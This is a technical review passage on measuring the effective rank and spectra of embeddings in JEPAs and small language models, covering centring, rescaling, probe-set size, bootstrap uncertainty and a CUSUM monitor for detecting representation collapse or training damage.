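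Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than effective rank. A long, thin ellipsoid has an intrinsic dimension of 3, however little its thin axes contribute to the variance. In practice, the estimate depends on the cloud's shape at the scale of the distance between neighbours, so it can miss an axis much thinner than that distance and can count noise of a similar size. The estimate is also less precise than the formula would imply. Across 260 image models and ten datasets, Arputharaj and colleagues found that estimates from different batches typically varied by 7.6%, and they note that TwoNN moderately underestimates dimensions above 20.

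### When one direction dominates

The choice of measure matters most when one direction has far more variance than all the others. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured variance in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 1,024 numbers at each layer. Before any further training, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14 of 28.

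| Layer | Rescaled tokens | Variance in top direction | Covariance effective rank | RankMe | RankMe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | no | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
| 14 | yes | 5.8% | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last | no | 13.4% | 193 | 771 | 823 |
| Last | yes | 13.1% | 192 | 765 | 818 |

The model was working normally, even though its covariance effective rank of 1.06 looks like severe collapse. Wang attributes the dominant direction to massive activations, which are very large values that large language models produce in a few coordinates for certain tokens. With 99.5% of the variance in one direction, the covariance effective rank cannot exceed about 1.07 even if the other 1,023 directions share the rest equally, so it is almost useless for detecting collapse among them.

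If the other directions shared the rest of the variance evenly and half of them then disappeared, the covariance effective rank would fall from 1.07 to 1.03, which is easy to overlook, while the centred RankMe would fall from 227 to 55.

Wang rescaled every token's embedding to the same length, by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates, so that a few very long embeddings couldn't dominate the variance. This raised the covariance effective rank at layer 14 to 309. Rescaling made little difference at the last layer, where the model had already applied a similar normalisation. Layer 14's covariance effective rank had been far lower than the last layer's, but after rescaling it was higher.

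Self-supervised image encoders can have the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in DINOv2-base, one direction explains 96.2% of the variance among image patch embeddings. The covariance effective rank of these embeddings therefore can't exceed about 1.5 out of 768. Adding registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, reduced that direction's share to about 4%.

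Whether to rescale the embeddings before measuring their spectrum should depend on the surprise score. A cosine score ignores the embeddings' lengths, so it makes sense to rescale them. For a score based on Euclidean distance between raw embeddings, the raw spectrum is more relevant. In Qwen's layer 14, 99.5% of the average squared distance between two tokens lies along a single direction. A Euclidean score there could easily depend on that direction more than on anything else, even though the space hasn't collapsed.

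Standardising columns, unlike rescaling rows, gives every coordinate a variance of 1, which can hide collapse. For example, three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4, 4 and 0.01 have a covariance effective rank of 2.02, which rises to 3 after standardising. Wang avoids standardising because the differences in variance are part of what the spectrum should show.

### What centring changes

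RankMe in its original form does not subtract the mean. Without centring, the decomposition is of

ZᵀZ/N = C + z̄z̄ᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix and z̄ the mean embedding. The extra term acts like additional variance in the direction of the mean. Depending on the shape of the cloud, it can lower the effective rank or raise it. The table shows three clouds, using singular values throughout.

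| Cloud | Effective rank, centred | Effective rank, not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in four dimensions with variance 1 in each, centred 10 units from the origin | 4 | 2.21 |
| Line with variance 100, with its mean 10 units from the origin at right angles to the line | 1 | 2 |
| Almost constant embedding of length 10, plus equal noise of standard deviation 0.001 in four dimensions | 4 | 1.003 |

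The last cloud has almost completely collapsed, yet its centred effective rank is as high as it can be, because centring removes the constant part and leaves only noise that varies equally in every direction. If every embedding were identical, the centred table would contain only zeros and its effective rank would be undefined. The uncentred effective rank is low for the collapsed cloud, but it is also low for a healthy ball far from the origin. Reporting the total variance alongside the centred effective rank distinguishes the collapsed cloud from the healthy ball.

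Centring can change whether the rank appears to rise or fall during training. Wang fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-0.6B at 15 times the normal learning rate, which damaged them. The centred RankMe fell in all three, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. The uncentred RankMe rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in the first two and fell by 1.5 in the third.

For a surprise score based on straight-line distance, the centred spectrum is usually the better match, because adding the same constant to the prediction and the target doesn't change the distance between them. A cosine score also depends on the position of the cloud of points, because the angles between points shrink as a cloud of a given size moves farther from the origin.

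### Where each measure responds

Arputharaj and colleagues tested three measures on artificial spectra so they could change a spectrum's shape while holding everything else fixed. They set λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), varied α from −2 to 2 and the number of coordinates from 100 to 5,000, and sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. At α = 0, all eigenvalues are equal. Positive values of α make the spectrum drop quickly and then level off, while negative values keep it nearly flat for a long way before it drops steeply. The real image models they plotted, with about 1,000 coordinates, had spectra of this last shape.

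Applying their formula to 1,000 coordinates gives the following values, with RankMe computed from the square roots of the eigenvalues.

| α | RankMe | Stable rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 825 | 334 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 999 | 557 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 787 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 2 | 180 | 1.6 | 1,000 |

RankMe barely changes when a flat spectrum begins to slope. Between α = 0 and α = 0.1, it falls by about 1, while the stable rank falls by almost half. On steeper spectra, the stable rank is already low and can't fall much further. It goes from 7.5 to 1.6 between α = 1 and α = 2, while RankMe drops from 787 to 180.

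The condition number changes little near α = 0 and grows quickly towards both extremes. It uses only the largest and smallest singular values, so it is 1,000 at both α = −2 and α = 2, even though the first spectrum has many strong directions and the second has only a few.

The experiments also show that dividing by d can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. For α of 0 or below, RankMe and stable rank grow roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, so dividing by d is fair. For positive α they grow more slowly. At α = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 coordinates raises the stable rank only from 7.5 to 8.2, so the stable rank divided by d falls by almost half even though the spectrum follows the same law.

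A power law changes all the eigenvalues together, so these experiments don't cover every form of collapse. For example, if 100 of 1,000 equal eigenvalues drop to exactly zero, RankMe and the stable rank both fall to 900, but the condition number stays at 1.

### What to report

Someone trying to reproduce an effective rank needs to know:

- the model and layer, and whether the embeddings come before or after the model's own final normalisation;
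- what one row of Z represents, such as an image patch, a frame or a whole clip;
- the probe set, the number of rows N and the number of coordinates d;
- any rescaling of rows, standardising of columns or centring;
- the exact formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and any threshold, fitting range or ε;
- the numerical precision;
- how the authors combined results from several videos or batches, and whether they divided by d or by min(N, d).

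*Variation-aware Temporal Correspondence for Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (2026) computes a normalised effective rank for each video from 16 randomly chosen patches in the central 9 × 9 region of each frame, then averages over videos. Pooling the patches from all videos first could give a very different result. If each of 100 videos varied along a single direction, and these directions were orthogonal, the average effective rank per video would be 1, but the pooled value could reach 100.

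Precision matters because the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of the singular values. If a singular value is one ten-thousandth of the largest, its eigenvalue is one hundred-millionth of the largest, which is smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Wang therefore accumulated the covariance matrix in 64-bit arithmetic, although the model produced 16-bit numbers.

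Wang's description of the measurement is also a good model in other ways. It specifies 256 held-out text sequences of up to 256 tokens each (about 31,000 tokens after removing padding), with the same sequences used at every measurement. It also gives the layer, the rescaling, the value of ε, and both the centred and uncentred versions of RankMe.

Publishing all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix is more useful than publishing a single effective rank, because a reader can use them to recompute every measure in the eight-row table above. The original, uncentred RankMe also requires the singular values of the uncentred embedding table, and intrinsic dimension requires the embeddings themselves.

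## Choosing which embeddings and inputs to measure

The spectrum depends on which layer the embeddings come from, what counts as one embedding, and which inputs are used and how many. A poor choice of any of these can make a collapsed model look healthy or a healthy one look collapsed.

### The embeddings that enter the distance

The spectrum should come from the embeddings that the surprise score compares, after any normalisation the score applies, because a neighbouring layer can have a very different spectrum. Many self-supervised encoders consist of a backbone and a small network called a projector. The training loss acts on the projector's output, but users usually keep only the backbone after training.

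*λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé et al., 2026) compares backbone embeddings with projector outputs for VICReg, LeJEPA and VISReg, whose losses spread out the projector's output. RankMe was typically higher for the projector outputs, and the backbone's rank was especially low for LeJEPA and VISReg. A LeJEPA model trained on 100 ImageNet classes had a backbone RankMe of 7% of its 512 dimensions, or about 36.

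A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Let the backbone output h = (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. These embeddings lie on a line, so their covariance matrix has rank one. If the projector outputs (h₁, |h₁|), the three points become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a triangle. The first coordinate has variance 2/3. The second is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2/3 − (2/3)² = 2/9. The coordinates are uncorrelated because the contributions from X = −1 and X = 1 cancel. The covariance matrix is therefore diag(2/3, 2/9), which has full rank and an effective rank (over eigenvalues) of 1.75.

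The projector computes its output from h alone, so it added no information, and two inputs with the same h still get the same projected embedding. It raised the rank by bending the line, because the rank of a covariance matrix is the number of straight directions the data spans, and a bent line spans two. A linear projector can't raise the strict rank, although it can raise the effective rank by stretching directions that were present but weak. If the backbone has dropped an anomaly, no projector can recover it, however high the rank of its output.

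Measuring the backbone when the score uses the projector's output can also mislead, because a projector can discard information that the backbone kept. Garrido and colleagues, who introduced RankMe, trained a VICReg model and tested how well a linear classifier could identify car models from its embeddings. Accuracy was 55.7% using the backbone's output and 12.0% using the projector's. On ImageNet, the training dataset, accuracy fell much less, from 68.2% to 59.7%. Their study compared rank after the projector with accuracy before it. This comparison can work for choosing between training runs, but it doesn't show that the two spaces contain the same information.

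Demirel and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the backbone's own spectrum. Apart from a small stabilising constant, the penalty is

½(‖μ‖² + tr Σ − log det Σ − d)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of d-dimensional embeddings. The term log det Σ is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so the penalty grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. Adding it to six existing methods raised the backbone's RankMe in all six, while the measurements after the projector changed much less. Anyone monitoring only the projector would have missed most of the improvement. Their full method, which penalises both spaces, reached 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a medium-sized network, compared with 69.7% for LeJEPA after equally long training.

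Adding LeJEPA's own regulariser, SIGReg, to the backbone reduced the average cosine similarity between different images from 0.58 to 0.01. But RankMe rose only from 7% to 9% of the dimensions, and classification accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.9%. Measuring similarity between images is therefore no substitute for measuring the spectrum.

### Predictions and targets

A surprise score compares predictions with targets, so both need a spectrum. The targets' spectrum shows in which directions observed scenes differ. The predictions' spectrum shows how much the predictor's output varies with the context. If m is again the average target z for a given context, and so the best prediction, then

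Cov(z) = Cov(m) + E[Cov(z | context)]

The best predictions therefore vary no more than the targets in any direction, and a somewhat smaller cloud of predictions is normal.

Nearly constant predictions are a problem even if the targets haven't collapsed, because the score then measures little more than distance from the average scene. It could flag an unusual scene, but not a common one that is wrong only in context, such as traffic driving on at normal speed after the light has turned red. If the targets have collapsed, a better predictor can't help. Predictions and targets can differ considerably in rank, as they did in Rabby and Auer's model of scientific papers, where several target-side ranks were below 2.

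### Tokens, frames and clips

Many video encoders produce one embedding per token (here, a small patch of the video). Engineers may average these embeddings over a frame or a whole clip. The spectrum should use the same unit as the score. The rows of the table should be tokens if the score averages the distances between individual tokens, or clips if it compares one averaged embedding per clip.

Averaging hides local variation. Suppose each token's embedding is the sum of a part that the whole clip shares, with covariance B, and a local part with average covariance A. Individual tokens then have covariance B + A. If the local parts are independent, the average of T tokens has covariance

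B + A/T

Averaging 196 token embeddings leaves only about 0.5% of the local variance, so the spectrum of the averages would hardly change even if training removed all local variation. If a pedestrian's presence shifts one token's embedding by a distance of 10, the average moves by only 0.05. Demirel and colleagues apply the same relation to several altered views of one image. They subtract A/V from the covariance of the averages over V views to isolate the differences between images.

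Token spectra can mislead too, because many encoders also represent a token's position. If a model ignored the picture and gave each of 196 positions its own fixed embedding, its tokens could still vary in up to 195 directions, even though every picture would get the same set of embeddings. Subtracting each position's average over the probe set would remove this variation and show that there is no other.

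Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, compared the two approaches on 30 speech models. One measure was the effective rank, computed from singular values, of all the short-frame embeddings together. The other first summed the embeddings in each recording, which they expected to lose useful information. After 50,000 training steps, the frame-level rank had a correlation of −0.93 with word error rate on the main speech recognition task, and the summed version had a correlation of −0.75. The negative correlations mean that models with higher rank tended to make fewer errors. After 200,000 steps, the summed version did better, at −0.74 against −0.63, so frame-level measurement was not consistently better, at least for predicting speech recognition. Summing also tends to give longer recordings vectors with larger norms,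 so some of the spectrum may reflect duration.

A model's anti-collapse penalty may not cover the embeddings that a particular surprise score uses. In their video experiments, Demirel and colleagues applied their penalty to the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole input. A linear classifier for human actions reached 45.7% on that token and 43.4% on the average of the clip's other features, which the penalty didn't act on directly. Training became unstable when they tried to extend the penalty to patch-level features and small crops.

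### A fixed probe set from deployment conditions

The probe set should stay the same between measurements, because otherwise a change in rank could come from the inputs instead of the model. Its inputs should match the conditions in which the detector will run, including the camera, the weather and the time of day. A probe set of empty motorways at noon may give a low rank because the scenes are so alike. Mixing several datasets can raise the rank, because the embeddings may vary with the camera or the city even if they hardly vary with what happens on the road.

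If the available inputs have the wrong mix, weighting can correct it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, weight each input by how common its kind is in the intended population, divided by how common it is in the sample. If night driving makes up 30% of deployment but only 10% of a 1,000-clip probe set, each night clip gets a weight of 3 and each day clip a weight of 0.78. The estimate then depends heavily on the 100 night clips. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the set is equivalent to about 690 equally weighted clips. Weighting can't supply conditions that are missing from the set.

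Near-duplicate frames make a probe set look larger than it is. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames but only 360 scenes if the scene changes every ten seconds. Repeating every row of the embedding table 300 times leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Real neighbouring frames differ slightly, so they add some information about variation within a scene but little about variation between scenes. A report should therefore give the number of independent scenes as well as the number of frames.

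### How many inputs are enough

The centred rank of N embeddings can't exceed N − 1, because the centred rows sum to zero, so the last row is determined by the others. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes a robot model trained in batches of 64 with 256-dimensional embeddings. Each batch's covariance matrix has rank at most 63, even if the encoder uses all 256 directions over the whole dataset. To get around this limit in training, Demirel and colleagues penalise random lower-dimensional slices of the embeddings and store embeddings from earlier batches, so that their image models have four embeddings for every dimension of the slice.

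Even well above this limit, small samples usually make a spectrum look more uneven than it is. By chance, the sample varies more in some directions than in others. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio calculated from a sample is too low. When all coordinates are available, as they are in an artificial network, their approximation becomes

1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true

*The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) derives the corresponding error for the covariance effective rank. If the true spectrum has r equal eigenvalues and N is much larger than r, the measured value is too low by about (r² − 1)/(2N). If the eigenvalues are unequal, the error depends on the whole spectrum, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/N and generally makes the measured value too low.

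The table shows the average measurements expected for Gaussian data with equal variance in 256 or 20 directions. The effective ranks are calculated over eigenvalues and come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about the covariance matrices of random samples.

| Independent inputs | Effective rank, true value 256 | Participation ratio, true value 256 | Effective rank, true value 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
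| 64 | 56 | 51 | 17 |
| 128 | 99 | 85 | 18 |
| 256 | 155 | 128 | 19 |
| 512 | 199 | 171 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 226 | 205 | 20 |
| 25,600 | 255 | 253 | 20 |

With 64 inputs, the healthy cloud appears to have collapsed to a fifth of its dimensions, while the rank estimate for the flat cloud is already nearly correct. A low rank measured on a small sample can therefore result from either the model or the small number of inputs.

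Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for RankMe after their tests indicated that this was enough for a highly accurate estimate. For embeddings with 2,048 coordinates, that is 12.5 images per coordinate, and the covariance effective rank would be only about 4% too low even if the embeddings varied equally in every direction. But 25,600 neighbouring video frames may contain far fewer independent scenes. Whetten and colleagues found that their frame-level rank rose very little beyond about one hour of randomly sampled audio.

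A practical check is to double N until the value settles. When the error is proportional to 1/N, the remaining error is about as large as the last change. In the table, going from 512 to 1,024 inputs raises the effective rank by 27, and the remaining error is 30. For the participation ratio, one can extrapolate with reciprocals, since 2/205 − 1/171 is almost exactly 1/256, the reciprocal of the true value. Each doubling has to add new scenes, because if it only adds frames from the same ten scenes, the value may settle quickly at a number that is far too low.

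Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator of the participation ratio. The ordinary estimate includes products in which the same input appears more than once, and these cause most of its error. The corrected one averages only over products of different inputs. They tested it on the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low, while the corrected one hardly changed with sample size. The method assumes independent inputs, so a video probe set should include only one clip per scene.

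### Noise and uncertainty

Noise can instead raise the estimate. In the earlier example of an encoder with 10 strong directions out of 1,000, increasing the noise's standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise the participation ratio from about 10 to 39, and more inputs wouldn't correct it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) deals with both errors in a language model by splitting each token's contexts into two halves and averaging the token's state over each half. It then computes the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages, where independent noise cancels on average. For video, two recordings of the same scene with independent sensor noise could serve the same purpose.

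A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a measured rank. Each of a few hundred repetitions draws as many scenes as the probe set contains, with replacement, keeps all the frames of each scene together, and recomputes the rank. Resampling individual frames would make the estimate look too certain, because frames from one scene are so similar. The spread of the results is more useful than their average, because a draw of 500 from 500 scenes contains only about 316 different ones, which tends to lower the rank. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports this effect for a threshold-based rank measured on 200 pairs of inputs. The resampled values varied by only one or two, but their centre was at or below the value from the full sample.

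The effective rank can be stable across samples even when the leading directions are not. Splitting the scenes into two halves and comparing the leading directions of each tests for this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) measured gradients in three large language models, using 200 text samples for each, and found that 96 to 107 components accounted for 95% of the variance. The space spanned by the top 128 directions was not stable between halves of the data, so the paper treats these counts as descriptions of the samples, not of the models. Similar instability in embeddings would matter for a surprise score that uses whitening, because whitening rescales the embeddings along their principal directions.

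## Reading the level and trend of effective rank

Even a precise measurement of effective rank has to be compared with something. Many researchers plot it during training and are somewhat reassured if it stays well above 1. *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* (2026) cites steady curves of RankMe and of the features' standard deviation as evidence that its three JEPAs, trained on health records, did not collapse. Together, the two curves are good evidence against complete collapse. Judging whether a particular value is healthy is much harder, because working models differ enormously in effective rank and a damaged model's rank can rise.

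### The case for rank

The theoretical case concerns linear models trained on the embeddings. A linear layer can raise the strict rank of its input by at most one, and a prediction of rank R cannot fit a table of labels Y with a squared error below

Σ_{r>R} σᵣ(Y)²

where σᵣ(Y) are the singular values of Y. With 100 equally common classes, these are all equal, so a prediction of rank 10 leaves at least 90% of the table's squared size unexplained. Low rank is a handicap here but doesn't rule out correct classification. If the 100 classes sit around a circle, a straight line can separate each of them from the rest in only two dimensions.

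Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 image models and 11 datasets. They trained the models with five self-supervised methods, varying settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the terms that oppose collapse. Within each method, models with higher RankMe generally classified images better. Choosing settings by the highest RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. In their ImageNet tests on the projector's output, the largest drop among nine such choices was 1.3 points.

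This is good evidence for using RankMe to choose between runs of one method, the only use Garrido and colleagues recommend. They call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. A few of their full-rank models were degenerate, and the VICReg model that best recognised types of car did not have the highest rank.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* compares an image JEPA and a text JEPA trained in matching ways. On held-out data, the image model's covariance effective rank settled at 4.7 to 4.85. The text model's rank stayed near 4.66 from about step 2,000 until step 9,340, when it jumped and the held-out loss spiked. The rank then fell to 1.57, and the model's embeddings ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. Five more text runs, each on a different sample of sentences, also ended with a rank near 1.

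The text method transferred badly too. Its accuracy was 50.0% on a two-way sentiment task and 33.3% on a three-way inference task, both equal to chance. BERT, a standard language model, reached 81.9% and 59.7%. These scores come from separate training runs on more data, so the experiments don't link rank and transfer in the same model.

The final fall in rank clearly showed failure, but the earlier values gave little warning. Before the jump, the text model had almost the same rank as the image model, although an estimate of how well its context predicted its target had already stopped improving. The rank then rose before it fell, and on the training data it climbed to between 494 and 545 while the held-out rank collapsed. Measuring only the training data would have shown an apparent hundredfold improvement.

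### Comparing different models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested whether rank predicts accuracy across 260 varied image models. They used two simple classifiers on each model's embeddings, a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if a measure puts the models in the same order as accuracy does and −1 if the order is reversed.

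| Dataset | RankMe, linear | RankMe divided by d, linear | Intrinsic dimension, linear | RankMe, neighbour | Intrinsic dimension, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 | 0.34 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 | 0.37 | −0.67 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
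| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 | 0.56 | −0.25 |

We can't infer much about an individual model from correlations this weak. If RankMe and accuracy jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.46 means that the model with the higher RankMe is the more accurate one in about 66% of pairs. For a correlation of 0.09, it is about 53%, barely better than chance. A correlation also gives no cutoff below which a model is faulty, and doesn't show that raising a model's rank would improve the model.

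RankMe appears to track accuracy much better within a single family of architectures. Its correlation with linear-probe accuracy was statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset, and reached 0.94 for RegNets (a family of convolutional networks) on Places-365. But when RankMe was divided by the number of coordinates, the 0.94 correlation became −0.28, which was not significant. Much of the original correlation may therefore come from width, since wider networks have room for more directions and are often more accurate. That part of the correlation doesn't help in monitoring one model, because its width doesn't change.

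The 32 purely self-supervised models are the closest to JEPAs in this study. Among them, RankMe correlated significantly with linear-probe accuracy on only two of the six datasets, and RankMe divided by d did so on three.

Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure overall, and lower values went with higher accuracy. This trend can't hold at the lowest values, because a collapsed encoder that maps every input onto a line has an intrinsic dimension of only 1. Accuracy at naming objects also differs from sensitivity to anomalies, so even a strong correlation in this table would not validate a surprise score.

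Training settings can also affect effective rank. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank (over singular values) of the weight matrix that turns a model's final state into scores for each possible next token. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, whereas the loss improved up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Some of the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay, which lowered their rank. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings. They studied weights, not input embeddings, but batch size and weight decay are also plausible causes when two JEPAs differ in rank.

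Kulkarni and colleagues' results also suggest that how fast the effective rank falls may matter. In Pythia-14M, an older language model, the rank dropped abruptly as the loss got worse late in training. In a similar model that they trained themselves, the rank declined gradually to a low level and the loss did not get worse. This is only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence at most.

Two studies of JEPAs that both started from LeWorldModel disagree about whether a higher rank is better. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies an extra loss term directly to the encoder's output, before the projector. The table shows its results on four control tasks after one pass through the data. The third column is the share of the embeddings' average squared length that comes from differences between inputs.

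| Version of LeWorldModel | Effective rank (centred covariance) | Share that differs between inputs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.2 | 0.01% | 21.5% |
| SIGReg only | 14.5 | 3.3% | 31.9% |
| SIGReg and the added term | 52.7 | 98.6% | 65.0% |
| No anti-collapse term | 69.4 | below 0.0001% | 24.1% |

The fully collapsed version has the highest effective rank because centring left only numerical noise, which happened to spread over many directions. The collapse is obvious from the third column. Of the two versions trained with SIGReg, the one with the higher effective rank did much better.

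By contrast, *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found that planning improved as effective rank fell. It applied SIGReg within random low-dimensional subspaces of the embedding instead of to the whole space, which lowered the covariance effective rank on all four of its tasks. Average planning success rose on all four, and it rose most where rank fell most, from 84.3% to 95.0% on TwoRoom and from 67.3% to 76.3% on Cube. On Reacher, the gain was only 1.3 points, well within the variation between six training runs.

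These results may be compatible. With SIGReg alone, Sun and colleagues' encoder produced embeddings that differed little between inputs, so more variation was useful. Zhao and colleagues measured the projected embeddings of fully trained models, where SIGReg may have forced variation into directions that simple tasks don't need, as Maes and colleagues suspected for TwoRoom. If so, the best rank is intermediate and depends on both the task and the use, because a direction that is irrelevant to planning could be the one in which an anomaly shows up.

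### Rank can rise as a model gets worse

Wang tested the trend directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on instructions and answers for 1,000 steps. Healthy runs used the full training set, while damaged runs repeated the same eight examples. The damaged runs ended with a higher average loss on held-out text (4.43 versus 2.53), but also with a higher centred RankMe (878 versus 813) and a higher covariance effective rank (329 versus 175). All three damaged runs showed this pattern.

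Effective rank increased because the variance became more evenly spread across directions. From the healthy case to the damaged one, the largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the top direction's share fell from 13% to 9%. Effective rank rises with a more even spread whether or not the new variation is useful.

The excessive learning rate described earlier instead lowered the centred RankMe, while the loss rose to 3.15. When Wang trained the model on maths problems at a high learning rate, its loss on new maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98, and its centred RankMe rose by 3 to 4. A rise in rank can therefore accompany either severe damage or a partly successful adaptation.

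### A monitor for both directions

Since rank can move either way, Wang built a monitor that watches for both. It tracks five statistics: centred RankMe, covariance effective rank, the 95% count, the average cosine similarity between embeddings, and a measure of how uneven the spectrum is. At every measurement, it converts each statistic to z, the distance from the healthy average in healthy standard deviations. It then updates a running total

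Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and sounds an alarm when S passes a threshold. A second total uses −z to catch falls. This standard method, called CUSUM, ignores small fluctuations but accumulates persistent ones. If the threshold is 12 and a statistic stays three standard deviations too high, S grows by 2.5 each time and triggers an alarm at the fifth measurement.

Each of three training runs began with 300 healthy steps. Wang then split each run into one healthy continuation and three altered ones, which used the eight repeated examples, the excessive learning rate and the maths problems respectively. Wang measured every continuation every 10 steps for 600 steps, calculated the averages and thresholds from the healthy continuations of two runs, and tested them on the third run. Each run served once as the test run, which gave nine tests on altered models and three on healthy ones.

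The monitor detected the change in all nine altered models within 10 to 60 steps. A monitor that checked only for a fall in centred RankMe would never have flagged the repeated examples.

However, an alarm that Wang set at three standard deviations above the healthy average of the held-out loss was usually faster. The spectral monitor was 10 to 50 steps slower in six of the nine tests, tied in two, and was faster in one, by a single 10-step interval. Its main advantage was that the direction of its first alarm distinguished the repeated examples, which raised RankMe, from the other two changes, which at first tended to lower it.

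It also raised false alarms on all three healthy test runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps. The main cause was that healthy runs differed from each other by more than each one fluctuated. One had a centred RankMe of 814.2, while the other two had 812.9 and 813.1, and the standard deviation was 0.5. The first run was about 2.4 standard deviations too high, which added 1.9 to S at every measurement and soon triggered an alarm. Subtracting each run's value at the split removed one false alarm, but the other two runs still triggered alarms after 140 and 240 steps.

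Two healthy runs are far too few to set such thresholds. The monitor makes ten tests at once, so an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per test, but two runs can only give an observed rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 5% would take 59 healthy runs that were not used to set the thresholds and that produced no false alarms.

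In *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, Kalinowski (2026) reports that an index based on the changing shape of the embedding cloud gave warning before accuracy fell, including in language-model fine-tuning. Wang points out that this evaluation tracks the index over time but doesn't test a calibrated stopping rule, so the index's false-alarm rate is unknown.

### What carries over to a JEPA

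Wang's results come from one small language model, but the arithmetic behind the rise in rank applies to any network. The text JEPA's rank jumped before it collapsed, which suggests that a rise can also be a sign of trouble in a JEPA. No one has tested whether training a video JEPA on too few scenes would raise its rank, as training on eight repeated examples did in Qwen.

The comparison with held-out loss probably doesn't carry over from language models to JEPAs. A language model predicts words, which stay the same however its embeddings change, but a JEPA predicts embeddings, so its held-out loss can fall because the encoder has discarded information. This happened when Min and colleagues removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel. In *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction loss was not consistently the best planner. A spectral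 monitor could therefore be more useful for a JEPA, because the loss is less reliable. None of these studies tested whether such a monitor would give warning before a surprise score stopped detecting anomalies.

### Setting a reference

No single effective-rank threshold for collapse suits all models. The image JEPA had a covariance effective rank of about 4.7, or 0.4% of its 1,280 dimensions, while Qwen had 175 after healthy fine-tuning, or 17% of 1,024. In *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, the effective rank ranged from 74 to 111 out of 192, or 39% to 58%. A 10% threshold would classify the image JEPA as collapsed.

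The best reference is a set of healthy runs of the same model, with the same training settings, probe set and formula, but different random seeds. These runs should have passed a direct test of what the model is for, because otherwise the reference may consist of collapsed models. The runs should also be compared at the same stage of training. In INTACT, another control model that Sun and colleagues trained with their added term, the effective rank rose from 28.7 a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data to 52.4 at the end of that pass. The model already succeeded at 82.6% of its tasks at the earlier point, so a threshold of 40 would have raised a false alarm.

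The lowest and highest healthy values make a poor acceptance range unless they come from many healthy runs. If n healthy runs set the range, another healthy run has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside it. That chance is 50% with three runs and 5% with 39.

With fewer runs, one can assume that healthy values follow a bell curve and calculate a range that should contain the next healthy value 95% of the time. This range is the average plus or minus 5.0 sample standard deviations for three runs, and plus or minus 2.4 for ten. Wang's three healthy continuations ended with centred RankMe values of 813.3, 812.7 and 812.5, which gives a range of 810.8 to 814.9. All nine altered models ended outside this range. The three with an excessive learning rate ended below it and the other six ended above it, so a lower limit alone would have missed those six.

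This range is valid for one statistic at one point chosen in advance. Checking every 10 steps, or checking several statistics, makes a false alarm more likely, so the range has to be wider. Falling outside the range also doesn't show that a change is harmful, since the models trained on maths were outside it too.

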